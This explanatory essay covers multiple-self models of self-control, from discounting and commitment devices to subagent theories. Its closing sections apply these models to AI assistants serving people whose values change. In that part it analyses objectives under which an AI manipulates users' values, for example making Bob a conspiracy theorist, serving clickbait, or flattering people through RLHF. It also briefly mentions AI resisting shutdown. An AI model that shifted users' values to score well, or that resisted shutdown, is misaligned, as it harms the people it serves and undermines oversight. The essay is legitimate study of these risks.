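Backward induction produces an intrapersonal equilibrium, in which each self does what is best by its own preferences, given what the later selves will do. It is a Nash equilibrium in which the choices must also be best in situations that never arise. For example, sophisticated Ruth decides not to join the gym because of what she would do as a member. Skalse and Abate prove that if the number of steps has an upper limit, there is always such an equilibrium in which no self chooses at random.

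The game can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose that on Friday Ruth can have a treat worth 1/2 immediately, or wait. If she waits, she can have a treat worth 1 on Saturday or one worth 2 on Sunday. On Saturday she will be indifferent between them, because the Sunday treat will be a day away and so worth 1 to her. On Friday she prefers the Sunday treat, because it is worth 2/3 to her then and the Saturday treat is worth 1/2.

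This gives two sophisticated policies. If Saturday Ruth would wait until Sunday, Friday Ruth should wait too, since 2/3 is more than 1/2. If Saturday Ruth would take the reward of 1, waiting is worth only 1/2 to Friday Ruth, so she loses nothing by having her treat immediately.

If she mixes the two policies by tossing a coin at each decision, Saturday's choice is random, so waiting on Friday is worth the average of 1/2 and 2/3, which is 7/12. Friday Ruth should therefore always wait, but the coin makes her take the immediate treat half the time, so the mixture isn't sophisticated. An exponential discounter can mix her best policies freely, because her selves agree about which options are equally good. To predict a sophisticated Ruth, an observer has to know how she breaks ties as well as what she values. Skalse and Abate therefore single out the policy that chooses among tied actions with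 equal probability, and they prove that there is only one.

### Commitment devices

A sophisticated person may do better by restricting what her later selves can do. Suppose Ruth gives a friend a deposit before joining the gym, and loses it if she joins and then goes home. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −1, so she will exercise if the deposit is worth more than 1 to her then. She never loses the deposit, and the plan is worth 1 to her at the start. Without the deposit she would stay at home and get 0, so she would pay up to 1 to set this up. A naive Ruth would pay nothing for it, because she already expects to exercise.

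Economists call such an arrangement a commitment device. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) cites an experiment in which people chose to set themselves deadlines, and field evidence that savers want products that restrict them. This demand for restrictions helps to distinguish broken plans from addiction as Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled it in 1988. In their model, the addict may be unhappy but would be even unhappier if someone stopped her, so she wouldn't pay for restrictions.

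Laibson studies a consumer who keeps savings in an asset that she must decide to sell one period before she gets the money. A self that wants to spend today therefore can't spend those savings. She could sell today in order to spend tomorrow, but a beta-delta discounter is patient when comparing tomorrow with later dates, so her craving for immediate pleasure gives her no reason to sell. Laibson suggests that financial innovation may have lowered the American savings rate by making assets easier to turn into cash, which removed opportunities for commitment.

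The economist Thomas Schelling named the study of such tactics "egonomics" in 1978. He described a contest for self-command between a "straight" self, which wants to keep to the diet, and a "wayward" self, which breaks it. Besides committing in advance, he recommended delaying tactics, clear rules and deals between the selves. Ruth could put her alarm clock on the other side of the room, wait ten minutes before taking a second helping, or allow herself cake only on Sundays.

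Schelling's selves take turns, so after breakfast on Friday Ruth's straight self is back in charge. It regrets the missed swim and can prepare for next week. In Strotz's model each self acts only once, so after the Friday self has acted, a new player takes over on Saturday.

### Personal rules as a repeated prisoner's dilemma

People also keep resolutions that nobody enforces. Ainslie's explanation is that a person can come to see each choice as a precedent for a whole series. To see why this helps, suppose that Ruth can have 10 now or 18 one step later. With k = 1 the 18 is worth 9, so she takes the 10. But suppose that she will face the same choice five times, at intervals of five steps. Taking the early reward every time is worth

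10 × (1 + 1/6 + 1/11 + 1/16 + 1/21) ≈ 13.7

and waiting every time is worth

18 × (1/2 + 1/7 + 1/12 + 1/17 + 1/22) ≈ 14.9

If she could decide once for the whole series, she would wait every time, because she judges most of the choices from a distance.

In fact each self controls only its own choice. Here is what today's self expects to get from the series:

| | Later selves wait | Later selves give in |
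|---|---|---|
| **Wait today** | 14.9 | 12.7 |
| **Give in today** | 15.9 | 13.7 |

Ruth gains 1 by giving in today, whatever her later selves do, but she is better off if every self waits than if every self gives in. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that weekday Ruth and weekend Ruth faced, spread over time. Ainslie and Monterosso argue that a person's will arises from this kind of relationship between successive motivational states. A personal rule such as "always wait" succeeds if Ruth believes her later selves will do what she does today. She then chooses between 14.9 for waiting and 13.7 for giving in, so she waits. If she believes they will wait whatever she does, she gives in and gets 15.9.

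Kirby and Guastello tested this link in a 2001 experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe. They found two sums for each participant, who preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were delayed by another ten days. They then offered the first choice again and explained that participants would also face it in 10, 20, 30 and 40 days and could choose differently each time. A third of the participants switched to the larger, later sum. When the researchers also suggested that the present choice best predicted later ones, 46 per cent switched, though the sample was too small for this increase to be statistically significant. When participants had to choose once for the whole series, 84 per cent chose to wait.

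These results support Ainslie's account but also show its limits. Most participants who preferred to wait when the series was binding didn't wait when they were free to change their minds. Some of those who switched may also have been close to indifferent between the two sums.

### Whether later selves can punish earlier ones

Two people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can keep cooperating because each can punish the other for a betrayal. Successive selves can't do this, because the earlier self is gone by the time the later one can respond. If Ruth stays in bed this Friday, next Friday's self can stay in bed too, but that does nothing to this Friday's self. If next Friday's self prefers to stay in bed, it is just doing what it wants.

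The reply is that no self has to punish another. Friday Ruth already cares about her later swims, though less than Sunday Ruth would like, so if she expects a lapse today to cause more lapses, that is enough to deter her. But she needs a reason to expect this, since her later selves will have the same options and the same impatience whether or not she swims today.

One possible reason is that the expectation can be self-fulfilling. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, Ruth can give up treats and receive 100 after 29 steps, which is worth 100/30 ≈ 3.33. Or she can take a treat worth 1. She then has a 99 per cent chance of facing the same choice two steps later; otherwise the game ends and she gets nothing more. Taking treats forever is worth only 3.01, so if she will never quit later, she should quit now. But taking one treat and quitting next time is worth about 4.1, so if she will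 quit next time, she shouldn't quit now. She can't reason backwards from a last step, because there isn't one, and Skalse and Abate conclude that a sophisticated person has to choose at random.

That conclusion holds if Ruth must follow the same rule at every visit. If she can count her lapses, she has another sophisticated policy. She quits at once, but if she ever takes a treat, she takes 33 more before she tries to quit again. One lapse then leads to a binge of 34 treats followed by quitting, which is worth 3.326, slightly less than the 3.333 from quitting now. The binge is credible because after the first treat she prefers the remaining 33 (worth 3.338 with the later prize) to quitting immediately.

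Bénabou and Tirole reject this kind of explanation for two reasons. Such games have infinitely many equilibria, so the theory doesn't predict which rule a person will follow. Successive selves can also renegotiate the threats. After her first treat, Ruth would much rather take one last treat and then quit (worth about 4.1) than go through with the binge. If she can talk herself into quitting that way, the threat of a binge no longer deters her from the first treat.

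### Reputation with oneself

Bénabou and Tirole's alternative is that a lapse changes what a person believes about herself. They assume that she doesn't know how strong her will is. The numbers below illustrate their model. On each of two weekends, Ruth can eat whatever she likes or try to avoid sweets:

- Not trying gives her 2, but it tempts her so much when she decides that she counts it as 4.
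- Trying and then giving in gives her 3.
- Trying and holding out gives her 9, minus 4 for the craving she has to endure, which leaves 5.

Ruth gains 6 more by holding out than by giving in. When the craving comes, a strong-willed Ruth subtracts 4 from that gain for having to resist it, so she holds out. A weak-willed Ruth subtracts 6.7, so she gives in unless she has another reason to hold out.

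Ruth discovers during the craving which kind of person she is. Bénabou and Tirole assume that she can later recall what she did but not what she discovered. They cite evidence that people remember pain and cravings poorly once they are calm, and that people tend to remember themselves too favourably.

A weak-willed Ruth will give in on the second weekend because there is no future left to protect. If Ruth thinks that she is strong-willed with probability p, trying is worth 5p + 3(1 − p). This is less than 4 when p is below one half, so in that case she doesn't try.

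Now suppose that on the first weekend she is 60 per cent confident that she is strong-willed. If she gives in, she will conclude that she is weak-willed and won't try on the second weekend, so she will get 2 instead of 3. For a weak-willed Ruth, the downside of holding out exceeds the benefit by only 0.7, which is less than the 1 she would lose later by giving in, so she holds out. What she would learn from a lapse gives her later selves a reason to act differently after it, which the repeated prisoner's dilemma lacked. Renegotiation wouldn't help her after a lapse, because she can't talk herself out of what she has learned.

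The effect depends on memory. If Ruth forgot half her lapses, she would lose only 0.5 on average from a lapse, and she would give in. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why people who write down their lapses tend to have fewer of them.

Ruth's initial confidence that her will is strong also matters. Suppose it is 40 per cent. If she held out whether her will was strong or weak, she would learn nothing from holding out. Her confidence would still be 40 per cent on the second weekend, too low for her to try again, so a weak-willed Ruth would have endured the craving for no gain. In equilibrium, a weak-willed Ruth gives in one time in three. A weekend without a lapse then raises her confidence to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 50 per cent, just enough for her to try again.

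Commitment devices can therefore do harm. If someone had locked away the sweets on the first weekend, Ruth would have learned nothing about herself, stayed at 40 per cent and not tried on the second. Bénabou and Tirole draw the same conclusion about children with very strict parents. On balance, they find that such controls help people with very little confidence, harm those with a moderate amount, and make no difference to those with a lot.

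### Rules that become too rigid

Sometimes giving in is sensible, for instance when Ruth is ill or her mother has baked for her birthday. Bénabou and Tirole therefore let the cost of holding out vary between easy and hard days. A strong-willed person always holds out on easy days, and a weak-willed person always gives in on hard ones. The other two cases distinguish four rules:

| Rule | Strong-willed, hard day | Weak-willed, easy day |
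|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Gives in | Gives in |
| Flexible | Gives in | Holds out |
| Bright-line | Holds out | Holds out |
| Compulsive | Holds out | Gives in |

The flexible rule is often the best, but it works only if Ruth can later tell a good excuse from a bad one. If she can always persuade herself that the day was hard, a weak-willed Ruth can give in on easy days with little damage to her self-image, and the flexible rule stops working. Under the remaining rules, she exercises less self-control on easy days, too much on hard days, or both.

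Under the compulsive rule, a strong-willed person holds out even when she would have judged in advance that it wasn't worthwhile. She is afraid that her later self would see any exception as a sign of weakness. Bénabou and Tirole apply this to misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. The fear of caring too little about the future drives such a person to act as if she cared too much about it.

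Some people seem to want protection from their own strictness. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments by Kivetz and Simonson, who let people choose in advance which prize they would receive if they won a lottery. About a quarter chose a luxury such as a massage or fine wine over cash of equal or greater value. When the alternative was credit towards grocery bills, only 8 per cent chose it over the cash. Those who chose the luxury said they would otherwise have spent the money on things like rent.

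Bénabou and Tirole's model doesn't fully escape the problem they found in repeated games, because when the difficulty of holding out varies, a confident person can have up to three equilibria, depending on how she interprets her lapses. She can relax if she accepts excuses, but if she accepts none, one lapse on a hard day ruins her confidence, so she has to be compulsive. Bénabou and Tirole also acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether reputation with oneself is what makes people follow rules.

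The model also applies only if Ruth is unsure how strong her willpower is. Someone in her fifties who has broken every diet for thirty years may learn little about her willpower from another lapse. A resolution would then do little to restrain her, but a deposit with a friend still could.

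## Competing motives as players acting at the same time

In the game between successive selves, Friday Ruth is the only player on Friday morning. At six she prefers to stay in bed, and Sunday Ruth, who wanted to swim, is no longer there to object. Many people would instead say that Ruth wants both to swim and to stay in bed, and has to make an effort to go. To capture that effort, theorists model two or more players acting at the same time.

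### A planner and a series of doers

Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, start from a gap in Strotz's account of commitment. If a man prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner time, and knows this when he shops at three, the change alone is no reason to buy the fish. But someone who always orders too much in restaurants, because he is hungry and the kitchen smells good, has good reason to phone in his order at three, since he himself thinks that hunger misleads him. So commitment is rational only if the person judges the earlier preference to be the right one, and Strotz's model includes nobody who can make that judgement.

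Shefrin and Thaler add a planner. The person also has a "doer" for each period, who decides how much to consume in that period and cares only about that consumption. The planner consumes nothing, but has preferences about how satisfied all the doers are. The planner and the doers conflict because every doer draws on the same budget. For example, suppose Ruth has eight slices of cake for two days. Each doer's satisfaction is the square root of the number of slices it eats, and the planner adds the two up. The first doer eats all eight slices, for a total of √8 ≈ 2.8. The planner would prefer four slices a day, for a total of 2 + 2 = 4.

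Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to the head of an organisation whose members have their own aims, and expect people to control themselves with the methods organisations use. They point to Christmas clubs, savings schemes that stayed popular even though they paid no interest for many years. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) included the published model (Thaler and Shefrin, 1981) among Thaler's contributions when he won the Nobel prize in economics.

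### What self-control costs

The planner-doer model deals only with saving and spending. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, offer a more general version with a long-run self and a series of short-run selves. Both kinds of self get the same utility from today's outcome, but the short-run self ignores the future. In each period, the long-run self first chooses how much self-control to exert, which changes what the short-run self wants but lowers utility for both. The short-run self then takes the action it now likes best. The long-run self can't commit to its future levels of self-control, so it has to choose again each period.

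The short-run self's response is easy to predict, because it plays only once and has no reason to think about later moves. The long-run self can therefore bring about any action by exerting just enough self-control to make the short-run self choose it. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the equilibria of this game are equivalent to the solutions of a problem with a single decision-maker, who maximises

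Σ δᵗ [u(aₜ) − C(aₜ)]

where u(aₜ) is the utility of the action at time t without self-control, C(aₜ) is the least self-control cost that produces the action, and δ is the discount factor. Both u and C can depend on the person's circumstances. The proof assumes that self-control always costs something, that enough of it can produce any action, that utility varies continuously, and that a negligible amount is enough to sway a short-run self who is indifferent.

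Suppose Ruth can have a reward of 10 today or 12 tomorrow. She doesn't discount future rewards in the ordinary way, but using self-control lowers her payoff by a quarter of the immediate pleasure she gives up. Waiting is then worth 12 − 2.5 = 9.5, so she takes the 10. If she had made a binding choice a week earlier, she would have chosen the 12. Neither reward was immediate then, so her short-run self was indifferent and she needed no self-control. Her choice reverses as it would under hyperbolic discounting, although her long-run self always ranks the 12 above the 10.

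If the effort of self-control reduces the value of waiting by only a tenth of the pleasure, waiting is worth 12 − 1 = 11 and Ruth waits. She would still give up as much as 1 unit of value to choose in advance, because that would spare her the effort.

Games between successive selves often have several equilibria, but this problem has just one solution in nearly all of Fudenberg and Levine's applications. It also yields a prediction about windfalls. If Ruth has to withdraw money before she reaches the shops, the short-run self who withdraws it isn't the one who spends it, so leaving it in the bank takes no effort. She should therefore spend more of an unexpected sum if she receives it in cash than if it is paid into her account, and she should spend all of the cash if the sum is small enough.

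The bank example also exposes a weakness in the model. If the short-run self cares only about the current period, a delay of one period removes all temptation, whether the modeller makes a period last a minute or a month. Fudenberg and Levine (2012) show in *Timing and Self-Control* that this makes the model too sensitive to timing, and that the problem disappears if the short-run self cares somewhat about the future.

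### One preference over menus

Since the game reduces to one maximisation, perhaps the second player was never needed. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explained the same behaviour in 2001 with a single person who has preferences over menus as well as over meals. In their model the value of a menu is

max(u + v) − max v

where each maximum is taken over the options on the menu. The function u gives an option's value when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. Suppose that for Ruth a salad has u = 4 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 2 and v = 1.5:

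| Menu | max(u + v) | max v | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Salad and burger | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Burger only | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

If the menu has both salad and burgers, Ruth eats the salad, because 4 is more than 3.5. But she would pay up to 1.5 to eat somewhere that doesn't serve burgers, because resisting one makes her worse off by that much. An ordinary utility function can't explain this, since under it a menu is worth as much as its best option, and adding an option never makes the menu worse. The game between successive selves can't explain it either, because in that game a sophisticated person pays to remove a temptation only if she expects to give in to it. So if someone pays to avoid a temptation she knows she would resist, that is evidence against both models.

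Her behaviour isn't evidence for two selves, however. In the example with the rewards of 10 and 12, let u be the size of each reward, and let v be 1 for the immediate reward and 0 for the later one. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula then gives max(11, 12) − 1 = 11, the same value as the dual-self model. The two models agree whenever the cost of self-control is proportional to the immediate pleasure given up.

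### What evidence could tell them apart

Fudenberg and Levine argue that each additional unit of self-control costs more than the one before. They cite experiments by Shiv and Fedorikhin and by Ward and Mann in which people found temptation harder to resist when their minds were busy. Shiv and Fedorikhin had people memorise a long or a short number and then choose between cake and fruit salad, and those with the long number chose cake more often.

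Rising costs can change what a person chooses. Suppose that resisting costs Ruth the square of the difference in temptation between the most tempting dessert on the menu and the one she picks:

| Dessert | u | v | Net value without cake | Net value with cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 4 | 0 | 4 − 1² = 3 | 4 − 2² = 0 |
| Frozen yoghurt | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 − 1² = 1.5 |
| Cake | 1 | 2 | – | 1 |

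Ruth chooses fruit over yoghurt, but switches to yoghurt when cake is also available. This violates menu independence. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula rules out the switch. It subtracts the same max v whichever dessert she picks, so adding cake can't reverse her choice between fruit and yoghurt.

If people do switch in this way, the formula is wrong, but this would not show that they have two selves, because one person with rising costs of self-control would also switch. Fudenberg and Levine accept that their model could equally describe a single self whose behaviour depends on two subsystems. They also cite brain scans that link impulsive and planned behaviour to different areas, but call their model a crude fit to the brain's structure. An intervention that weakened only one subsystem would be better evidence. Memorising a number might do this, but a theorist who believes in a single preference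 can reply that cake becomes more tempting when the mind is busy. Shefrin (2025) claims that the evidence favours the behavioural approach over the game-theoretic one, though he is judging a model he helped to invent.

### A committee in which every member has a veto

Alignment researchers have borrowed the idea of several parties in one mind, usually more than two. Kaj Sotala draws on Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy, in a series of posts on multi-agent models of mind. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, he asks why people keep doing things they know make no sense. On his account, a planning subagent looks for the best thing to do, and protector subagents override it when a situation resembles one that once ended in catastrophe. If other children had humiliated Ruth at a swimming pool, a protector might keep her in bed on Friday even though she knows that nobody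 at her club would laugh at her. Sotala describes how minds might work but doesn't support his account with a theorem.

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) models a person's preferences as those of a committee of subagents. It describes someone who likes both pepperoni and mushroom pizza and refuses to swap whichever she has for the other. No utility function over toppings produces this behavior, because whatever scores the toppings had, she would accept a swap in at least one direction. A committee can produce it if one member wants pepperoni, another wants mushrooms, and each can veto any swap. More generally, if a person has a finite number of options and her preferences contain no cycle, some committee of this kind reproduces them. The minimum number of members is the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example.

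This is the unanimity rule with the addition that the committee keeps what it has when its members disagree. Ruth therefore stays where she is, whether that is in town or near her parents. The model doesn't cover her choice if she has just sold her house and has to live somewhere new. Wentworth also leaves out uncertainty and calls extending the model to include it a wide-open problem.

A reader objected that this argument depends entirely on the unanimity requirement and not on the subagents. Wentworth largely agreed. If subagents can interact in any way, some set of them will fit almost any pattern of preference. Kalai and colleagues found the same problem with multiple rankings.

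### Whether the members would make a deal

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. With David Lorell, he argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that a committee of this kind is unstable, because its members can all gain by giving up some of their vetoes. Their example has two people who share a pizza:

| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
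| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Someone occasionally offers to replace John and David's pizza with another chosen at random, and they accept only if both prefer it. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, which would leave him 1 worse off and David 2 better off. David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, which would leave him 1 worse off and John 2 better off. But the two changes together would take them from mushroom to pepperoni and leave each of them 1 better off.

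They can therefore agree in advance to give up their vetoes. If offers of pepperoni are much more common than offers of anchovy, David might end up worse off, so they decide at random whether to drop each veto. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. Suppose the deal shifts 10 per cent of cases from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 per cent from anchovy to pepperoni. The net effect is to shift 10 per cent of cases from mushroom to pepperoni, and each gains 0.1 on average.

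Such a deal is possible whenever the committee prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option. Ruth, for example, prefers the cheaper flat near her parents to the more expensive one but can't rank either against staying in town. If no such trio exists, the options fall into groups, with every option in one group preferred to every option in the next, and numbering the groups gives a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members will keep making deals until the committee acts on a single utility function.

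They present this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof, and list what it takes for granted:

- The members ignore the future when they accept or refuse a pizza, but consider it when they make the deal.
- They agree about which offers are likely to come.
- They learn nothing along the way that changes how useful a pizza is for later trades.

They suggest remedies, such as agreeing on a policy instead of a fixed ranking, or adding bets when beliefs differ, much as Alice and Bob bet on the colour of Critch's cake. The members must also be able to make binding agreements, and bargaining must not break down. These are strong assumptions to make about Ruth's motives, because no court can enforce a contract between them.

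Critics object that incomplete preferences don't imply a committee. A person may have gaps in her preferences because she lacks information or time to think, in which case she has no competing motives that could make a deal. She also doesn't need a deal to avoid the loss. If she looks ahead, she can accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni and still have no preference between the two. The example therefore shows only that refusing every swap between unranked options is a poor policy, not that everyone should have complete preferences.

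The dispute matters for AI because Elliott Thornley proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they wouldn't resist shutdown. If such a system had reason to complete its own preferences, this safeguard might not last. *Selection processes for subagents* raises a similar worry about people. If the brain contains a market of subagents, making them all smarter and better at communicating might produce a coherent agent, but not necessarily one that pursues what the person would want on reflection.

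### Bargains, coalitions and power struggles

Scott Garrabrant, who studies the theory of rational agents, proposed in 2022 that an agent should treat its parts as parties to a Nash bargain, so that it doesn't neglect any of them completely. Such an agent can prefer a coin toss between two options to either one, and Garrabrant accepts that this violates the independence axiom. He therefore doesn't expect a well-functioning group of subagents to maximise one expected utility. His proposal is about how an agent ought to weigh its parts, and applying it to Ruth would still require a zero point for each of her motives.

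Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, proposes a research programme that understands agents of every size as coalitions of smaller agents with their own goals. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a 2026 post written under his mentorship, suggests what such a theory should include. Its example is Bob, who thinks of himself as both a vegan and a good member of his family. Each preference stays dormant until something brings it to mind, as shopping does for his veganism and visiting home does for his family loyalty. The two conflict when his family cooks him chicken for Christmas.

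Whichever preference loses, Bob feels guilty, and the guilt keeps that preference in his mind until he makes up for the loss. If he eats the chicken, he may give money to an animal charity. If he refuses it, he may go out of his way to be grateful for everything else. The post treats this as a power struggle in which a defeated preference regains influence by occupying his attention. It contains no equations or proofs, but its account of guilt suggests that a person who has just acted against one of her values should favour it afterwards, which could be checked in behaviour. A single reward function could produce the same pattern if the state recorded what Bob had eaten.

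A comment on the post considers why many people go on partying for years, even when they have a long-term motive to stop. Someone who drank too much at a party wants to be productive the next morning, and so has a reason to prevent the next party. If the desire to party concerned only the current night, it would give the person no reason to preserve it, and the long-term motive should eventually win. The comment suggests that the desire isn't entirely short-sighted, because friends and advertising keep reviving it and because some people make partying part of who they are.

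### Separate learners for separate needs

Experiments with artificial agents can test whether a mind made of parts has practical advantages. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built a simulated agent with four needs, comparable to food and water. The agent moved around a grid where the resource for each need was concentrated in a different place, and it could see only the squares around it. The level of each need fell a little at every step, and the agent had to keep all four levels close to 5.

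One version of the agent had a single neural network, which learned from one reward that combined all four needs. The modular version had four smaller networks with the same total number of adjustable parameters. Each network received all of the agent's observations but was trained on the reward for only one need, and it estimated how much of that reward each move would bring in the future. The agent added the four estimates for each move and chose the move with the highest total.

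The single learner performed well only after a long initial period of random moves, while the modular agent did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one module's goal provides exploration for the others. When the agent heads for water because it is thirsty, the module for food learns about parts of the grid that it would not have led the agent to. Their 2023 article, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, reports that modular agents also coped better as the number of needs increased, and proposes that the same advantages may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves".

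In another test, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the four levels at 20 halfway through training. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single learner did not clearly recover. But the two versions had different reward formulas, and this may account for part of the result. Each module's reward was the reduction in the square of its level's distance from 5. The single learner's reward was the reduction in

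√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

where d₁ to d₄ are the four distances. Suppose that one need is 1 away from its target and the agent corrects this. A module earns 1² − 0² = 1. With the fixed level 15 away from its target, the single learner earns √(15⁴ + 1) − √(15⁴), or about 0.002. If the fixed level stayed in the formula, as the published description implies, the single learner had almost no incentive left to look after the other needs. A single learner rewarded with the sum of the four modules' rewards would have been a fairer comparison.

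The modules are also players only in a loose sense. They don't bargain, use vetoes or predict what the others will do, and adding up their estimates resembles a weighted sum with equal weights. So the experiment is evidence about whether it helps to learn about each need separately, but much weaker evidence about how conflicts between motives such as Ruth's get resolved.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) tested agents on a task with a predator, in which the most urgent objective kept changing. A modular design did best on average, but one study used only three training runs and another used six. The design learned to give one module clear control at any moment, though not necessarily the right one. In *CURIOUS* (2018), a single network that learned many goals for a robot arm outperformed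 a set of separate experts. The goals were similar, so the network could apply what it had learned for one to another, although it was also more prone to forgetting.

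## Which version of a changing person an AI should serve

In the games of the last two sections, Ruth's selves and motives dealt only with each other. An AI assistant that works for her over many years has to decide which of them to serve, and it may also change what she values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman much like Ruth. Because of health problems, she asks her assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though this would have horrified her when she made the first request.

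When Ruth stays in bed on Friday, she regrets it by Saturday. The woman in this example has no regrets, so the assistant can't tell from her later preferences that anything went wrong.

### A model in which values can change

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to a dynamic reward MDP, or DR-MDP. Its state consists of the state of the world and the person's cognitive state θ, which includes everything in her mind that affects how she evaluates events. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. The AI's action at each step can change the world, the cognitive state or both.

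Every reward function scores every possible step, including steps taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. Ruth in her fifties can therefore have a view about how an AI should treat her at eighty, and at eighty she can have one about how it treated her in her fifties. A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as values, because methods that learn rewards from behaviour don't reliably separate them. This means some changes of reward function in a DR-MDP are not preference changes in the strict sense.

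The main example concerns a user called Bob. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob's original values** | 10 | −100 |
| **Bob's values as a conspiracy theorist** | −100 | 100 |

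His original values imply that the AI should never show him such content, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while his altered values imply that it always should. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

Now suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's rewards as he feels them at each moment. He still has his original values at the first exposure, so that exposure scores −100, and each later one scores 100. Over H steps, altering him is worth 100(H − 2) and leaving him alone is worth 10H. When H is 2, the totals are 0 and 20, so the AI leaves him alone. When H is 3, they are 100 and 30, so the AI turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

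A defender of this objective might reply that if Bob objects to becoming a conspiracy theorist, his score for the first exposure should account for all the years that would follow, which would put it far below −100. But the altered Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could go on outweighing each other forever.

Adding Bob's values to the state may not solve this problem, although recording promises and cake there solved some earlier problems with reward functions. A single reward function could then depend on his current values, but the most natural one scores each moment by the values he has at that moment, which is the objective that led the AI to alter him.

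The scores alone can't determine what the AI should do. Carroll and colleagues use the same scores for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. While tired, she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is energised, she wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would accept the nudge for Diana but reject the conspiracy theories for Bob. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, the reason for treating them differently must be something the model leaves out.

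### Eight objectives and where they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could pursue for a person whose values change. In the table, R(θ, t) is the score the person would give step t if she were in cognitive state θ. Her actual state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end. Under each objective, the AI maximises the expected value of the corresponding sum.

| Objective | Rule |
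|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t): score each moment by her values at that moment |
| Final reward | Σ R(θ_H, t): score everything by the values she ends up with |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ₀, t): score everything by the values she started with |
| Natural-shift reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ without the AI) × R(θ, t): score each moment by the values she would have had then without the AI |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t), but only using policies under which her values develop as they would have without the AI |
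| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t) for the present step only |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ*, t), where θ* is a cognitive state that someone has picked out as the right one |
| ParetoUD | Choose a policy that every possible version of her scores at least as high as doing nothing, and that no other such policy Pareto dominates |

The last name stands for Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability".

Two more cases help test these rules. The first is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He won't pursue it unless his AI assistant motivates him, and if he does become a poet, he will hate it. The second is a reader of a news site that can show him either news or clickbait. While he trusts the site, he scores news at 5 and clickbait at 8. Clickbait permanently destroys his trust, after which he scores news at 2 and clickbait at 1.

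Here is what the AI does under each objective if it can plan several steps ahead, Bob starts with his original values and the reader starts out trusting the site:

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Alters him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Alters him | Encourages him until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
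| Natural-shift | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait, then news once he has lost trust |
| Privileged, using original values | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Real-time reward can even favour a change that every version of the person opposes. Suppose a woman scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 under her original values, and at 25 and 20 under her altered values. Both versions prefer that the AI do nothing. But over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50 and influencing her at every step earns 180, because she scores everything higher after the change. The sum gives equal weight to points from both versions of her, and nothing in the model justifies this. Carroll and colleagues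 argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly optimise real-time reward, since they count clicks and other engagement at each moment.

Final reward gives the AI even more reason to change people, because it ignores the objections they had beforehand. Even an AI that plans only one step ahead has reason to expose Bob, since he will score the exposure at 100 afterwards. The AI encourages Derek to write until the last step and then stops, so that he recovers his old ambition and approves of his years as a poet, which he hated at the time. RLHF resembles this objective if we count each word of a response as a step, because people compare responses after reading them, when the text may already have persuaded or flattered them.

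Under initial reward, the AI gains nothing from changing the values by which it will be judged, but it may still change a person's values as a side effect of giving the original person what she wanted. Ambitious Derek wants to be a poet, so the AI makes him one and keeps him one, although he now scores every step at −10. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his values, the AI keeps him that way and converts him again if he drifts back to his original outlook. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

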